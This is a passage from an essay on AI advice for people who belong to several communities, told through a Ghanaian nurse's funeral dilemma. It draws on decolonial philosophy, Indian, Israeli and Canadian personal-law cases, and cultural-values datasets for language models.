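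Deliberation needs the people whom the decision affects. An assistant could help by drafting what Ama wants to say to her aunts, or by carrying proposals between relatives in Kumasi and the couple in Leeds. But a lineage's meeting excludes her partner and the ward manager, so it may reach full consensus on a decision that harms them. The hospital's own procedures leave out the aunts. Ama would have to bring everyone together herself, and the aunts have already said that they do not want to meet her partner.

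## Do pluriversal thinkers have their own account of a person with several worlds?

Decolonial critics of AI borrowed the word "pluriversal" from Latin American theory, where it mostly concerns how whole peoples can coexist. Writers in the same tradition have also described people who live between communities since at least the 1980s, often from their own experience, although such people seem as hard for this view to account for as Pojman's Mary was for relativism. Unlike African and Confucian philosophers, who rank some obligations, these writers mostly refuse to rank a person's communities.

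### Travelling between "worlds"

María Lugones, an Argentine philosopher who spent her career in the United States, began *Playfulness, "World"-Travelling, and Loving Perception* (1987) with a puzzle about her own character. She thought of herself as playful, but people in some Anglo-American settings found her serious, and she agreed that she was serious there. She thought that feeling ill at ease explained some of this, but not all of it. She concluded that she was both playful and not playful, that she was a different person in each setting, and that in each she could remember being the other.

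Lugones calls such settings "worlds". A "world" must have real people living in it, but it can be as large as a society or as small as a few friends, and one person can live in several at once. "Travelling" is the shift from being one person to being another. It is often involuntary, and outsiders become good at it because they have to. It isn't acting, because there is no single self underneath playing the parts.

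She also lists four ways to be at ease in a "world": speaking its language fluently, agreeing with its norms, being among people one loves, and sharing a history with them. With her relatives in Kumasi, Ama probably has all of these except agreement with their norms about her partner. On the ward she may agree with every rule, but nobody there remembers her uncle. An adviser who knew this would understand what Ama stands to lose much better than one who knew only that she is Akan and a nurse.

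Taken literally, the claim that she is several people makes it hard to explain why one of them must keep another's promises. If the niece promised her uncle a proper burial and the nurse is someone else, the nurse has promised nothing. The philosopher Mariana Ortega, in *In-Between* (2016), keeps most of Lugones's description but argues that there is one self, which occupies many positions and experiences all of them as its own. Ortega's version fits Ama better, since her relatives will expect the promise to hold in Leeds too.

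### Split or curdled

Lugones's 1994 essay *Purity, Impurity, and Separation* distinguishes two kinds of separation. A cook can separate an egg cleanly into yolk and white. When mayonnaise curdles, it separates into oily yolk and yolky oil, and the cook cannot recover the original ingredients. Lugones thinks people with several memberships are like the curdled mayonnaise, because each membership has already changed the others. Being Akan affects how Ama works as a nurse, and being a nurse affects how she acts as a niece. Lugones uses the term "fragmentation" for treating such a person as a sum of clean parts, and she thinks it makes people easier to control.

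In *Toward a Decolonial Feminism*, Lugones traces the habit to colonial rule, which divided human from non-human and, among those it counted as human, men from women. On her account, the colonisers classed Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as neither men nor women in the full sense, so the categories excluded them from the start.

This sets her somewhat apart from the intersectional writers who criticise Sen, though Madva and colleagues cite her as an ally. According to *Beyond the "Logic of Purity"*, an essay on Lugones, intersectional accounts often confuse fragmentation with multiplicity, keeping categories such as race and gender, each modelled on its most privileged members, and then combining them. That seems unfair to Crenshaw, who showed how the categories failed the women at General Motors. But it is a fair warning about a designer's table, because the columns would remain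 separate categories however many of them were crossed.

The same 1994 essay distinguishes between "transparent" and "thick" members of a group. Transparent members assume their own needs and ways are the group's, and the group agrees. Thick members know they are different and see the group push their needs to the margins. A designer who asks a community for its norms will mostly hear from transparent members, who are likely to be sincere. In Ama's lineage, the aunts are transparent and Ama is thick, so the set N(lineage) would record the aunts' view as the lineage's, although Ama belongs to it as much as they do.

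Lugones also doubts that anyone can survey her memberships from outside, as ranking them seems to require. She writes that the multiple subject "lacks the unidimensionality and simplicity required to occupy the privileged vantage point", a sentence Ortega (2022) quotes at the head of *Critical Impurity and the Race for Critical Phenomenology*. Even if Lugones is right, Ama can compare two demands on her week without surveying her whole self, just as people compare job offers without a theory of who they are.

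### The neighbourhood, the bar and the movement

Nothing so far explains why living in several worlds would hurt. A chapter of Lugones's *Pilgrimages/Peregrinajes* (2003), written in both Spanish and English, describes a case close to Ama's. A Latina lesbian goes at night to a bar where women dance together. The next day she passes as heterosexual at work and among married women planning bridal and baby showers. Her neighbours gossip that she is a lesbian but never speak to her as one. Once a week she meets other Latina lesbians in a room in Chicago's gay district, far from the gossip. Later she becomes an activist in the lesbian movement, known for criticising its racism.

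She has a place in each setting, but Lugones calls the result a split self. The neighbourhood respects her as long as she keeps quiet, and the movement lets her speak only as its Latina critic, at a distance from Latino neighbourhoods. Neither community has to change. Lugones tells of a woman in Tucson putting up posters for an event whose sponsors included a group of Latina lesbians. A shop owner agreed to display the poster if she cut off that group's name. When she asked whether lesbians were not part of *la raza*, the Latino people, he said they were not part of his *raza*.

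The psychologists Roccas and Brewer describe people who keep their memberships in separate settings, without saying whether this is good or bad. For Lugones, that depends on who made the separation and what the person loses by it. Someone who never mentions her stamp collection at work has lost little, but the woman in the chapter would lose her neighbours' respect if she spoke.

The remedy is for women like her to confront both cultures where they meet and to change them. Lugones adds that they should do this in a Latino way, so that they use the culture as they change it. The chapter offers no guidance on individual decisions, and Lugones does not claim that it does.

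### Anzaldúa and the new mestiza

A *mestiza* is a woman of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Brighenti and Gago (2017), in *La hipótesis del mestizaje en América Latina*, date the Latin American dispute over such mixing to around 1900. They say it spread worldwide in the 1980s and 1990s, when it became central to multicultural theory. The best-known book from that period is *Borderlands/La Frontera* (1987) by Gloria Anzaldúa, a Chicana writer from the Texas side of the Mexican border.

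Anzaldúa's "new mestiza" copes with conflicting cultures by developing "a tolerance for contradictions". She learns to be Indian in Mexican culture and Mexican from an Anglo point of view. She does not settle the conflict by joining one side, and she is wary of spending her life opposing one because that would tie her to what she opposes. Anzaldúa acknowledges that the clash of voices leaves the new mestiza perplexed, restless and indecisive. Anzaldúa also recalls a student who thought "homophobia" meant fear of going home, and finds this apt because lesbians fear that their families will not take them in.

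Anzaldúa also describes what the new mestiza does as steps someone could follow. The new mestiza takes an inventory of what she has inherited and from whom, then sifts it, reinterprets what is worth keeping, and breaks openly with oppressive traditions in all her cultures. This fits badly with Anzaldúa's claim a few pages earlier that the new mestiza rejects nothing, unless Anzaldúa means that she rejects practices but no people or ancestors.

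An inventory would let Ama separate two requests that came in the same phone call. She may well want to help bury an uncle, and she may want to break openly with the expectation that she leave her partner behind. Dworkin's test for family obligations gave a similar answer, but Anzaldúa reaches hers without asking whether the family's practice creates a duty. However, the inventory requires a judgment about which traditions are oppressive. That judgment doesn't come from any of the cultures in the inventory, and the aunts would dispute it.

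Lesbian writers have worked on particular traditions in this way. *Tortillera* means a woman who makes tortillas, and is also slang for a lesbian. Faller Moura (2022), in *Cooking as Mestizaje in Alicia Gaspar de Alba's "Making Tortillas"*, reads the poem, which uses both senses, as a reconciliation of Chicana lesbian identity in the kitchen, the room most associated with a traditional wife. Critics have been harsher about Anzaldúa's own borrowings. María Josefina Saldaña-Portillo, in *Who's the Indian in Aztlán?* (2001), objected that Chicano writers, including Anzaldúa, take up Indian figures from the past and have little to say to living Indigenous people.

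### Black and white that look grey

The Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui is suspicious of mixture for a related reason. In Latin America, governments have often praised mixing when they meant that Indigenous people should stop being Indigenous. Her alternative is *ch'ixi*, an Aymara word for a grey made of small black and white spots, which looks uniform from a distance although the two colours remain separate. In *Ch'ixinakax utxiwa* (2010) she uses the word for societies, and for people like herself, in whom Indigenous and European elements coexist, conflict with and complement one another without fusing. She contrasts this with hybridity, which suggests a harmonious new blend, and notes that a mule is a hybrid and cannot reproduce.

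In Lugones's image of curdled mayonnaise, each part has altered the other, whereas in Rivera Cusicanqui's picture both keep their full strength. Which is more accurate probably varies with the membership and the person. Ama's manner with patients may owe a good deal to her upbringing, which looks like Lugones's curdling. Her years in Leeds have not weakened her lineage's claim on her for the funeral, which looks more like Rivera Cusicanqui's black spot beside a white one.

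Rivera Cusicanqui also makes a political argument against sorting people by community. When Bolivia and its neighbours began to recognise "original peoples", they tied that recognition to rural territories and an ancient way of life. She argues that this makes a majority look like a minority and leaves out Aymara traders and migrants in the cities, who are as modern as anybody. She also accuses Walter Mignolo, from whom Mohamed and colleagues took the term "pluriversal", and other scholars at North American universities of building careers on ideas from the Andes. An AI company that cited her work to justify an "Aymara" setting would be open to both criticisms.

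In *Un mundo ch'ixi es posible* (2018) she connects the idea with Gregory Bateson's "double bind", in which someone receives contradictory commands and can neither obey both nor leave. She thinks people can learn to live inside a contradiction and make something of it. This is plausible for a culture over generations, but for a person facing a deadline it sounds more like enduring the contradiction than making something of it.

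### Partly connected worlds

The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar did much to spread the word "pluriverse" with *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018). He starts from the slogan of the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico, who want a world in which many worlds fit. Escobar thinks that different practices produce different worlds, whereas the usual modern view is that cultures hold different beliefs about one world. One of his examples is a father and daughter paddling a canoe down a river on Colombia's Pacific coast, where tides, mangroves and spirits all belong to the life they lead. He doesn't think such worlds are isolated from each other. Black communities on that coast won collective title to land under a Colombian statute, so the same people live by the river and deal with government lawyers.

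Escobar writes about communities and seldom about one person's dilemma. Marisol de la Cadena, a Peruvian anthropologist whose work he draws on, comes closer to doing so with the idea of "partial connection", which she takes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Two things are partially connected when they neither form one whole nor stand apart as two complete units. In 2006 de la Cadena went to a demonstration in Cuzco against a proposed mine with her friend Nazario Turpo, a Quechua ritual specialist. She feared for the pastures that local people depended on. Turpo did too, but he also expected Ausangate, the great mountain of the region, to be furious and perhaps to kill people. They both opposed the mine, for reasons that partly overlapped.

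Turpo also worked for a travel agency and advised a museum in Washington, so no one who knew him could have assigned him to a single world. If worlds overlap like this, pluriversal ethics need not assign each person to one, and the function c(u), which gives every user exactly one community, misdescribes the view. To that extent, pluriversal thinkers can answer the charge. But their principle that no world should become the standard for the others then also applies to the worlds within one person's life, and Ama lives in at least three. If she pays the large share and goes alone, the lineage's standard has prevailed for that week, and the principle gives her no way to act without letting one world's standard prevail.

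### Flattening in AI systems

Similar ideas have reached AI research. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that a system can offer many answers and still impose one view of what exists, since its categories fix what it can notice. The paper calls this "ontological flattening", and a diagnosis requires four conditions:

- The original concept is contested or depends on its context.
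- The system fixes it as a restricted category, measure or rule.
- Disagreement and uncertainty disappear, or count as noise.
- The people affected have no real power to contest or revise the category.

One of the paper's cases comes from a project on public space. Participants proposed 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of generated images, and the project trained an image model on the majority preferences. People favoured the new model over the old one more often than not, but many comparisons came out neutral, which is the nearest thing in the data to refusing to rank. Mushkani thinks that a neutral verdict may express a balanced trade-off or a disagreement, and that training shouldn't force it into a preference.

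The paper draws on Jürgen Habermas and on studies of classification and cites none of the Latin American writers above, so it is more a parallel to their work than an application of it. It is a workshop paper, and it offers its three cases, which come from the author's own earlier projects, as illustrations.

Ama's assistant, with its single community field, meets all four conditions if she cannot see or change the entry. If its designers let her edit the field, she can contest the category, so the fourth condition fails and the diagnosis no longer applies, even though the field still holds only one value. Lugones would still call this fragmentation. The test detects hidden categories better than crude ones, and many companies would be satisfied with an editable label.

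Mushkani accepts that institutions must make decisions and proposes "provisional consensus", meaning decisions with public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise them. That is sensible for a city that has to build a street, but harder to apply to a burial, which happens only once and can't easily be revised.

### Options that no community has listed

Suppose Ama's family wants an answer by Friday. Telling her that she is curdled, or that her worlds are partially connected, may stop her from feeling that something is wrong with her, but she would still have to decide whether to book a flight.

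The best reply on behalf of these writers is that the table of four options is part of the trouble, because each option is defined by what some group already demands. In a 1990 essay on agency under oppression, Lugones made a similar point about practical reasoning. People who live in two worlds can form an intention in one that they can't carry out in the other. Ama can "attend as a couple" in Leeds, but if she walked into the same funeral with the same woman among her aunts, people would see a niece with a friend. Acting well may therefore mean creating an action that neither group already recognises.

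Ghanaian migrants have done this with funerals. When a relative dies in Ghana, many hold their own gathering in Europe, and the guests give money as they would at home. Ama could hold one in Leeds with her partner as joint host, send the donations to Kumasi, and keep her shift. This changes what counts as taking part in the burial, which a compromise between existing demands would not do.

An assistant that looked up each community's norms would not find such an option, because the sets contain only actions on which a community already has a view. Nor could it confirm in advance that one would be acceptable, since whether the aunts treat the gathering as an honour or an evasion depends on how they respond when Ama proposes it. The glossary that opens Lugones's chapter similarly defines a conversation as a word or gesture that anticipates a response without fixing its meaning beforehand. Escobar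 makes a similar point about whole communities, which he thinks can change their traditions in traditional ways.

A new option isn't necessarily a good one, though. If Ama brought her partner to Kumasi as "a friend from work", that might satisfy both the lineage and the couple, and a system looking for something everyone accepts would favor it. But it would be passing, which is what splits the woman in Lugones's chapter. So these writers do supply a test, which is whether an option requires someone to deny who she is and leaves the exclusion untouched. The test is useful for an adviser, but it puts freedom from oppression above what any community wants, which ranks reasons even if it doesn't rank memberships. Choosing an option that passes the test can also be dangerous. In 2024 Ghana's parliament passed a bill to jail people for identifying as gay, though the president at the time did not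 sign it. Ama could reasonably prefer to have her partner called a friend for a week.

Lugones does not promise that invention will succeed. She writes that people in the spaces between worlds have "a diminished agency", which they use to resist. Casalini, in *Oppressione, resistenza ed emancipazione in María Lugones*, describes the in-between space as a doorway to liberation that does not guarantee it. *Complex Communication and Decolonial Struggles* adds that Lugones doubts whether people who meet there will understand one another, or even themselves. An adviser should therefore expect Ama to revise her first account of what she wants as she talks.

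Money and time set a harder limit. However she redescribes her situation, she can spend her savings only once, and if the aunts reject the Leeds gathering on Thursday, she still has to decide by Friday how much to send. The work of inventing also falls on the person least able to do it. Kate Rushin wrote *The Bridge Poem* for *This Bridge Called My Back* (1981), an anthology Anzaldúa edited with Cherríe Moraga. Its speaker is sick of translating between her mother, her father, the white feminists and the Black church people, and tells them to find another connection to the rest of the world.

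## What happens when the law lets people choose which community's rules apply to them?

An assistant that records only one community for each user resembles an older arrangement in law. India, Israel, Kenya and several other countries apply different rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance to members of different religious or ethnic groups. Lawyers call these rules personal law because they follow the person, not the place where she lives. Judges applying personal law need to know which community someone belongs to before they can decide her case, and if she belongs to more than one, they need a rule for choosing between them.

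### How the law assigns people

Indian courts apply one family law to Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, another to Muslims, and others to Christians and Parsis. The Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 also covers almost anyone who is not a Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jew, so an atheist from no particular community will usually count as a Hindu in a divorce. A child with one Hindu parent counts as Hindu if brought up in that parent's community. Like the function c(u), these rules assign each person exactly one community.

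Giving a religious court sole authority over a matter such as paternity can leave someone with no court to turn to. *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (Ayelet Shachar, 2000) describes a Muslim woman in Israel who sought support for a daughter born outside marriage. The Muslim court held that a man who had not married the mother was not the father, and suggested that she try a civil court. The civil court replied that only the Muslim court could decide a Muslim child's paternity. The Supreme Court left the religious ruling in place but sent the claim for money back to the civil court, which could treat biological fatherhood as a separate matter and recognize the man as the girl's father for support, though not for religious purposes.

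Communities also need the state to recognize them. In Israel, the Karaites, a Jewish group that rejects rabbinic law, had religious judges whose decisions carried state authority even though no statute granted it. According to ICLRS's *Border Disputes* (2025), a post from a law and religion institute, the Supreme Court allowed this as a temporary solution.

### Marrying out

Indians of different religions can marry in two main ways. One partner can convert to the other's religion, although several states now penalise conversions that officials judge improper. The couple can also use the Special Marriage Act of 1954, a secular law open to a man and a woman of any religion. Couples who have already had a religious wedding can register under it too. The Act then governs their divorce, and the general law of succession usually replaces the personal law of their religious communities on inheritance.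 If both are Hindus, a 1976 amendment keeps them under Hindu inheritance law.

Couples who opt out of personal law under India's Special Marriage Act must give 30 days' public notice, which gives disapproving relatives time to find them. In 2021 the Allahabad High Court ruled that couples could refuse to have the notice published. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to extend the act to same-sex partners. In India, neither personal law nor secular marriage law would recognise Ama and the woman she lives with as a couple.

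Other people may also treat someone who opts out of a community's rules as having left the community. Goolrokh Gupta, a Parsi, married a Hindu under the Special Marriage Act in 1991 and went on practising her own religion. A local Parsi trust barred women who had married non-Parsis from its temple and funeral ground, and she feared missing her parents' last rites. In 2012 the Gujarat High Court treated her choice of marriage law as a choice of religion, presuming that she had taken her husband's. She appealed, and in 2017 the trust told the Supreme Court that it would let her attend the rites.

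The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in protecting people's right to opt out of their community's law. A Muslim man in northern Greece left everything to his wife in an ordinary Greek will. His sisters sued, and the Greek courts applied Islamic inheritance law because he was a Muslim, so his widow lost three-quarters of the estate. In *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), the European court ruled that this was discrimination. It held that a state may offer a minority its own law but may not force members to live under it.

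### Shah Bano

The best-known Indian dispute concerned Section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which applied to everybody. It let a magistrate order a man with sufficient means to support a wife who could not support herself, including a divorced wife who had not remarried.

In 1975 Shah Bano's husband, a lawyer in Indore, turned her out after more than forty years of marriage. In 1978 she asked a magistrate for 500 rupees a month. He then divorced her by *talaq*, the husband's declaration of divorce in Muslim law. He argued that Muslim law required him to support her only during *iddat*, a waiting period of about three months, and that he had already paid that support and returned her *mahr*, the sum a husband promises his wife at marriage. The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month, and the High Court raised this to 179.20.

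In April 1985 five Supreme Court judges upheld the award. They held that Section 125 applies whatever a couple's religion, and added that the Quran supported their ruling. Many Muslim organisations objected to judges interpreting scripture, and large protests followed. That November, Shah Bano put her name to an open letter rejecting the judgment. In it she explained that religious men from Indore had visited her and told her what Islamic law required. They may have persuaded her or worn her down, and we can't tell which from the letter. Anyone who thinks, like Sen, that people should choose which of their memberships takes priority has to decide whether to respect her claim under Section 125 or her later rejection of the judgment.

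Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986, which required a former husband to make "a reasonable and fair provision" for his wife within the *iddat* period. After that, a woman in need was to seek support from her relatives, and then from the board that manages Muslim charitable endowments. Section 5 let a couple choose the general law instead, but only if both declared that they wanted it. A husband who expected to pay less under the 1986 act had no reason to sign.

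Shah Bano's lawyer, Danial Latifi, challenged the act. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld it by reading "within the iddat period" as a deadline for payment, not a limit on the amount. A divorced husband therefore had three months to make provision for the rest of his former wife's life, or until she remarried. The ruling required much of what the act's sponsors had wanted to avoid.

High courts kept disagreeing about whether a divorced Muslim woman could still use Section 125. The Supreme Court of India answered the question in *Mohd. Abdul Samad versus The State of Telangana & Anr* (2024). Samad had divorced his wife in 2017 and offered her 15,000 rupees for the waiting period, but she refused it. A family court ordered him to pay her 20,000 rupees a month while the case was pending, and the High Court halved the sum. He argued that she could use only the 1986 act, because it was the special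 law for Muslims.

Both judges rejected this. Justice B. V. Nagarathna pointed out that Section 5 gave the husband a veto, and held that a woman who applies directly under Section 125 doesn't need his consent. Under the final order, the "option lies with" the divorced woman, who can use either law or both. If she uses both, the magistrate takes the first award into account so that she is not paid twice. A Muslim woman who married and divorced under the Special Marriage Act can also use Section 125. The criminal procedure code that replaced the old one in July 2024 keeps the same remedy in Section 144.

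The ruling lets a woman claim under her community's law without giving up her rights as a citizen. This works partly because both laws concern money, so a court can subtract one sum from the other. What Ama's lineage and her partner want can't be offset in this way.

### The state codes

Several Indian states are reducing the number of laws to choose from. India's constitution has always named a uniform civil code, meaning one family law for all religions, as a goal. Uttarakhand brought one into force in January 2025. The president approved Gujarat's on 17 September 2026 and Assam's on 29 September, but both states must still issue rules before their codes take effect, according to Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu* (2026). Madhya Pradesh has also passed a bill. The home minister, Amit Shah, wants all 21 states that the ruling alliance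 governs to have codes by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP’s state-by-state push for UCC raises a key question* (2026).

Gujarat's code bans polygamy, gives sons and daughters equal property rights, and requires unmarried couples who live together to register with the authorities. It also invalidates customary divorces outside court and punishes them with up to three years in jail, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu’s assent, becomes 2nd state after Uttarakhand* (2026). Supporters present the code as equality for women, and opposition members call it anti-Muslim. Both can be true, since a rule that helps a Muslim wife may come from politicians who want to assert power over her community.

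Even these codes sort people by group, because Gujarat and Assam exempt the Scheduled Tribes, the communities that the constitution lists for special protection. Custom governs much of their family law, and somebody has to prove what the custom is. In July 2025 the Supreme Court heard a claim by a Gond woman's heirs to a share of her father's land. The lower courts had rejected it because the heirs could not prove a custom that let daughters inherit. The Supreme Court instead required proof of a custom that excluded daughters, and since nobody had proved one, the heirs got an equal share. The outcome depended on the default for an unproven custom, and anyone who applies a community's norms needs a default for when the norms are unknown.

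### Okin, Kukathas and the right to leave

Political theorists disagree about whether a state should give groups this authority. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that it often shouldn't. She thought most cultures have rules that help men control women, and that these rules mostly govern the home, where personal law applies. Giving a group control of family law therefore gives its men more power over women. Older women often help enforce the rules, so consulting a community's representatives, even female ones, may not reveal the harm.

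Chandran Kukathas took nearly the opposite view in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He sees a cultural group as an association whose authority rests on its members' willingness to go along with it. In his view, outsiders have no right to enforce equality inside the group as long as members are free to leave.

Shachar objects that the people whom a group treats worst are usually the least able to leave, because they lack money, connections or the majority's language. Most members were also born into the group, so staying is weak evidence of consent. She compares Kukathas's position with that of nineteenth-century American courts that would not protect beaten wives, reasoning that a wife who stayed had agreed to it. Okin later added, in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), that girls in many groups get less schooling and marry earlier than boys, which makes the right to leave hardest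 to use for those who need it most. A defender of Kukathas can reply that states have a bad record too, as with the Aboriginal children whom Australian officials took from their families. That is a reason to distrust officials, but it doesn't help members who lack the means to leave.

Shachar is just as critical of Okin, and accuses her of treating women who stay in their communities as victims who cannot see their own situation. Many of these women value their communities and are working to change them. Shachar quotes Okin as saying that women might be better off if some cultures died out. The quotation is a little unfair, because Okin added that it would be better for the cultures to change.

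According to Shachar, both positions force a woman to choose between her rights and her culture. Okin would have the state protect her rights at the expense of her culture, while Kukathas would have it disregard her rights unless she leaves her community. Shachar thinks forcing this choice on her is wrong, because she is both a citizen and a member of her community.

### Shachar's three principles

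Her alternative, which she calls joint governance, has three parts:

- **Authority divides by sub-matter.** Family law combines separate questions. One is status, or who is married to whom, and another is the division of property and the care of children.
- **Neither side has a monopoly.** If the group decides status, the state decides property, so that neither can settle a divorce alone.
- **Members have clear options.** If the group offers no remedy for a problem, a member can take it to the state on terms that both authorities fixed in advance.

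Shachar's example is an Orthodox Jewish divorce. A civil court can end the marriage under state law, but the wife cannot remarry within her faith until her husband agrees to a *get*, a religious bill of divorce. Some husbands refuse unless the wife gives up money or custody. Shachar imagines a couple with no children and savings of $10,000. Suppose state law gives each spouse half once they have lived apart for, say, a year, whether or not their community still regards them as married. Each expects $5,000, so both have good reason to settle. If the husband could use the *get* to bargain, and being free to remarry were worth $3,000 to her, he could demand up to $8,000.

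The example proves less than Shachar claims. The husband still controls the *get*, and the property rule doesn't stop his wife from paying him $3,000 for it out of her half afterwards. The rule does protect her from having to settle because she has run out of money. A 1986 Ontario statute goes further by letting a court set aside a settlement if one spouse's removal of a religious barrier to remarriage was part of the bargain.

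Shachar admits that money will not move a husband who refuses out of spite. Her third principle then lets the wife turn to the state, which ends the civil marriage but leaves her married in the eyes of her faith. Shachar expects the option to work mainly by leading rabbis to press such husbands, so that they keep their authority over who is married. There is some evidence for this, since Orthodox leaders asked New York to legislate against the abuse of the *get* in 1983, when growing numbers of women were leaving. But that was one well-organised community, and a group that would rather lose dissatisfied women than change may not respond. Shachar later called the approach transformative accommodation, and *The politics and risks of the new legal pluralism* (Cohen 2012) criticises it as a defence of legal systems based on status.

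### Consent in Ontario

Ontario, Canada, let people choose which rules applied to them without the state assigning them to a community. Its Arbitration Act of 1991 allowed couples to take family disputes to a private arbitrator and choose the law the arbitrator would apply, and courts would enforce the result. Jewish and Christian tribunals operated under the act with little public attention. In 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a lawyer who led a small conservative group, announced a tribunal that would apply Islamic law to Muslims who agreed to it.

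The government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, to review the question. In December 2004 she recommended keeping religious arbitration and adding safeguards such as independent legal advice. Muslim women's organisations were among the strongest opponents, and in September 2005 the premier, Dalton McGuinty, announced that religious arbitration would end for all faiths. Under a 2006 amendment, family arbitration has legal effect only if it is conducted under Canadian law.

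The tribunal was formally voluntary, but Mumtaz Ali had said in a 1995 interview that a Muslim who opted out of such a system might be close to committing apostasy. A woman might have recently immigrated on a visa sponsored by her husband, and her relatives might tell her that a good Muslim goes to the tribunal. If she signs, a judge who later reads the agreement sees an adult's signature. Legal advice would help her more with ignorance than with fear, because she would still have to face her relatives afterwards. Shachar's *Privatizing Diversity* (2008) names three worries about the plan: doubtful consent, pressure from the community and the difficulty of leaving.

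She also doubts that the ban solved them. Women who want a religious divorce still have to go to religious authorities, and the tribunals may continue out of the state's sight. She prefers regulation in advance, and praises the Canadian Supreme Court's decision in *Bruker v. Marcovitz* (2007). A husband had promised in a civil divorce settlement to give his wife a *get* and then refused for 15 years. The court made him pay $47,500 for breaking the promise, without having to rule on Jewish law.

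### Shopping for a law

Lawyers use the term "forum shopping" for choosing a favourable court or law. Jitender Mathur, a Hindu with a wife and three children, became a Muslim in the 1980s and married a second woman, who had also converted. Hindu law allowed only one wife, while Muslim law in India allowed four. Mathur then promised his first wife that he had returned to Hinduism and would support her and the children. The second wife told the Supreme Court that she was still a Muslim, that he did not support her, and that neither personal law protected her. In *Sarla Mudgal* (1995) the court held that a Hindu husband who converts is still bound by his first marriage, so if he marries again, the second marriage is void and he is guilty of bigamy.

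Jewish spouses in Israel have had some choice of court without having to convert. Only a rabbinical court can grant their divorce, but it shares jurisdiction over property with the civil family court, and traditionally the spouse who filed first chose between them. Lawyers describe this as a race to file, and a law in force since 2016 slows it by making couples try to settle before they sue.

In both countries the option favoured whoever had better advice and less to lose. The *Samad* ruling gives the option only to the divorced wife, who usually has less money. This works for maintenance, where the weaker party is fairly easy to identify. It would be much harder to say whether Ama, who earns an English salary, is weaker than the aunts who can keep her from a funeral.

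### Advice that binds nobody

Much of this does not carry over to an assistant, because its advice has no legal force. If it advises Ama by her lineage's norms, she can ignore the answer or ask again as a nurse, without a statute that lets her opt out. But it also can't protect her as a magistrate can by jailing a man who will not pay maintenance. Shachar's pressure on community leaders would be missing too, because it depends on an authority that the state shares with them and could take back.

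Dividing a question into sub-matters does carry over to AI guidance, because an assistant could draw on a different source for each. Ama's aunts know best how the family mourns, her contract governs her shifts, and she and her partner know what they can afford. The *get* cases suggest that an assistant should watch for people making one part conditional on another, as when relatives offer a place at the funeral in return for money and the partner's absence.

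The Indian cases also show that it matters who controls the choice. Section 5 of the 1986 act offered a choice that one spouse could block. A community setting on a shared family account could similarly let one relative block another's choice, so designers who give users control over it should ask who else can change it. Shopping for a favourable rule would also be easier with an assistant. Mathur had to convert, but a cousin could ask an assistant Ama's question under several communities' norms in a minute and forward only the answer that suited him.

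Advice can do harm even when nobody has to follow it. In 2005 Imrana, a woman in northern India, accused her father-in-law of rape. Islamic scholars, asked by a journalist rather than by Imrana, issued a *fatwa*, a non-binding legal opinion, that she could no longer live with her husband. In *Vishwa Lochan Madan* (2014) India's Supreme Court held that nobody is obliged to obey a *fatwa*, and that no institution should issue one about a particular person's rights or duties unless that person has asked. An assistant could follow the same rule if Ama's cousin asked it to judge what she owes so that he could post the answer in the family's group chat. It could explain to him how Akan families usually share funeral costs, but not say what Ama owes unless she asks.

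## How do AI datasets and language models treat people with several memberships?

Researchers who want language models to follow community norms have to assign people to communities, as judges who apply personal law do. The researchers do this much earlier, when they choose whose answers will represent a community, and they also have to decide how to treat people who belong to two.

### Screening for one culture

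Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made these choices with unusual care in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* Their dataset, Re3Culture, records the values of people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The headline figure is more than 700 participants, and the country counts add up to 924, including 342 in Singapore. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires, wrote rules of conduct for topics such as family and work, and answered more than 6,000 questions about particular situations.

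The researchers looked at each person's nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background, and self-identified culture. They admitted people for whom these indicators together gave "consistent evidence of sustained affiliation with the target community".

Some people's indicators conflict. A woman in Osaka whose grandparents came from Korea might speak Japanese at home and hold a South Korean passport. Her language and residence would point to Japan, while her nationality and family would point to Korea. The screening criteria contain no rule for mixed backgrounds, and we can't conclude that the researchers turned away anyone like her. But requiring consistent evidence would work against her, probably in both countries.

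The questionnaire also gives the Osaka woman few ways to describe herself. It asks which culture participants identify with "most", offering ten national cultures and "other", and then asks the same about their family. The lists for ethnicity, religion and main language are similar, and none has an option for "mixed" or "both". She could answer "Japanese" for herself and "Korean" for her family, which would record a difference between generations but not that she is both Japanese and Korean.

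Screening respondents makes sense because someone who wants to know what Japanese families expect of a married son should ask people who have lived with those expectations. It becomes a problem if an assistant built on such data also serves the people whom the screening tends to leave out. Yao and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of respondents thought it at least "somewhat necessary" to align language models with their culture, but three of the four possible answers expressed some need for it, and the study had recruited people with a clear tie to one culture. People with ties to two cultures might want such alignment more, or might dread it.

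Singapore is a partial exception. Everyone in that sample had to report an affiliation with Singaporean culture, but the researchers recruited across Chinese, Malay, Indian and other ethnic backgrounds. These participants' ethnic and national memberships fit easily into the dataset because one falls within the other. The dataset also records each person's age, gender, religion, occupation and marital status, which researchers can use to compare subgroups, but the country column alone determines which community a person's answers help to define.

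The form has two gaps that would matter for Ama. It has no question about sexual orientation, and it allows only three marital statuses: single, married, and divorced or separated. A woman who had lived with a female partner for ten years would appear as single. Religious gay people may well have taken part in the study, but nobody could identify their answers.

### Answering twice

Yao and colleagues asked participants to answer the situational questions both with what their community broadly expects today, even if they disagreed with it, and with what they themselves thought right. One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay out of the spotlight. When answering for the community, the participant ranked modesty first and reward for competence second, but their personal answer put reward for competence first and left modesty out.

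This improves on data that mix the two, because an assistant that learned only from the community answers would give this participant advice that the participant had already rejected. But the two standards are those of a person and her community, while Ama's problem is that her lineage, ward and household each have their own standard.

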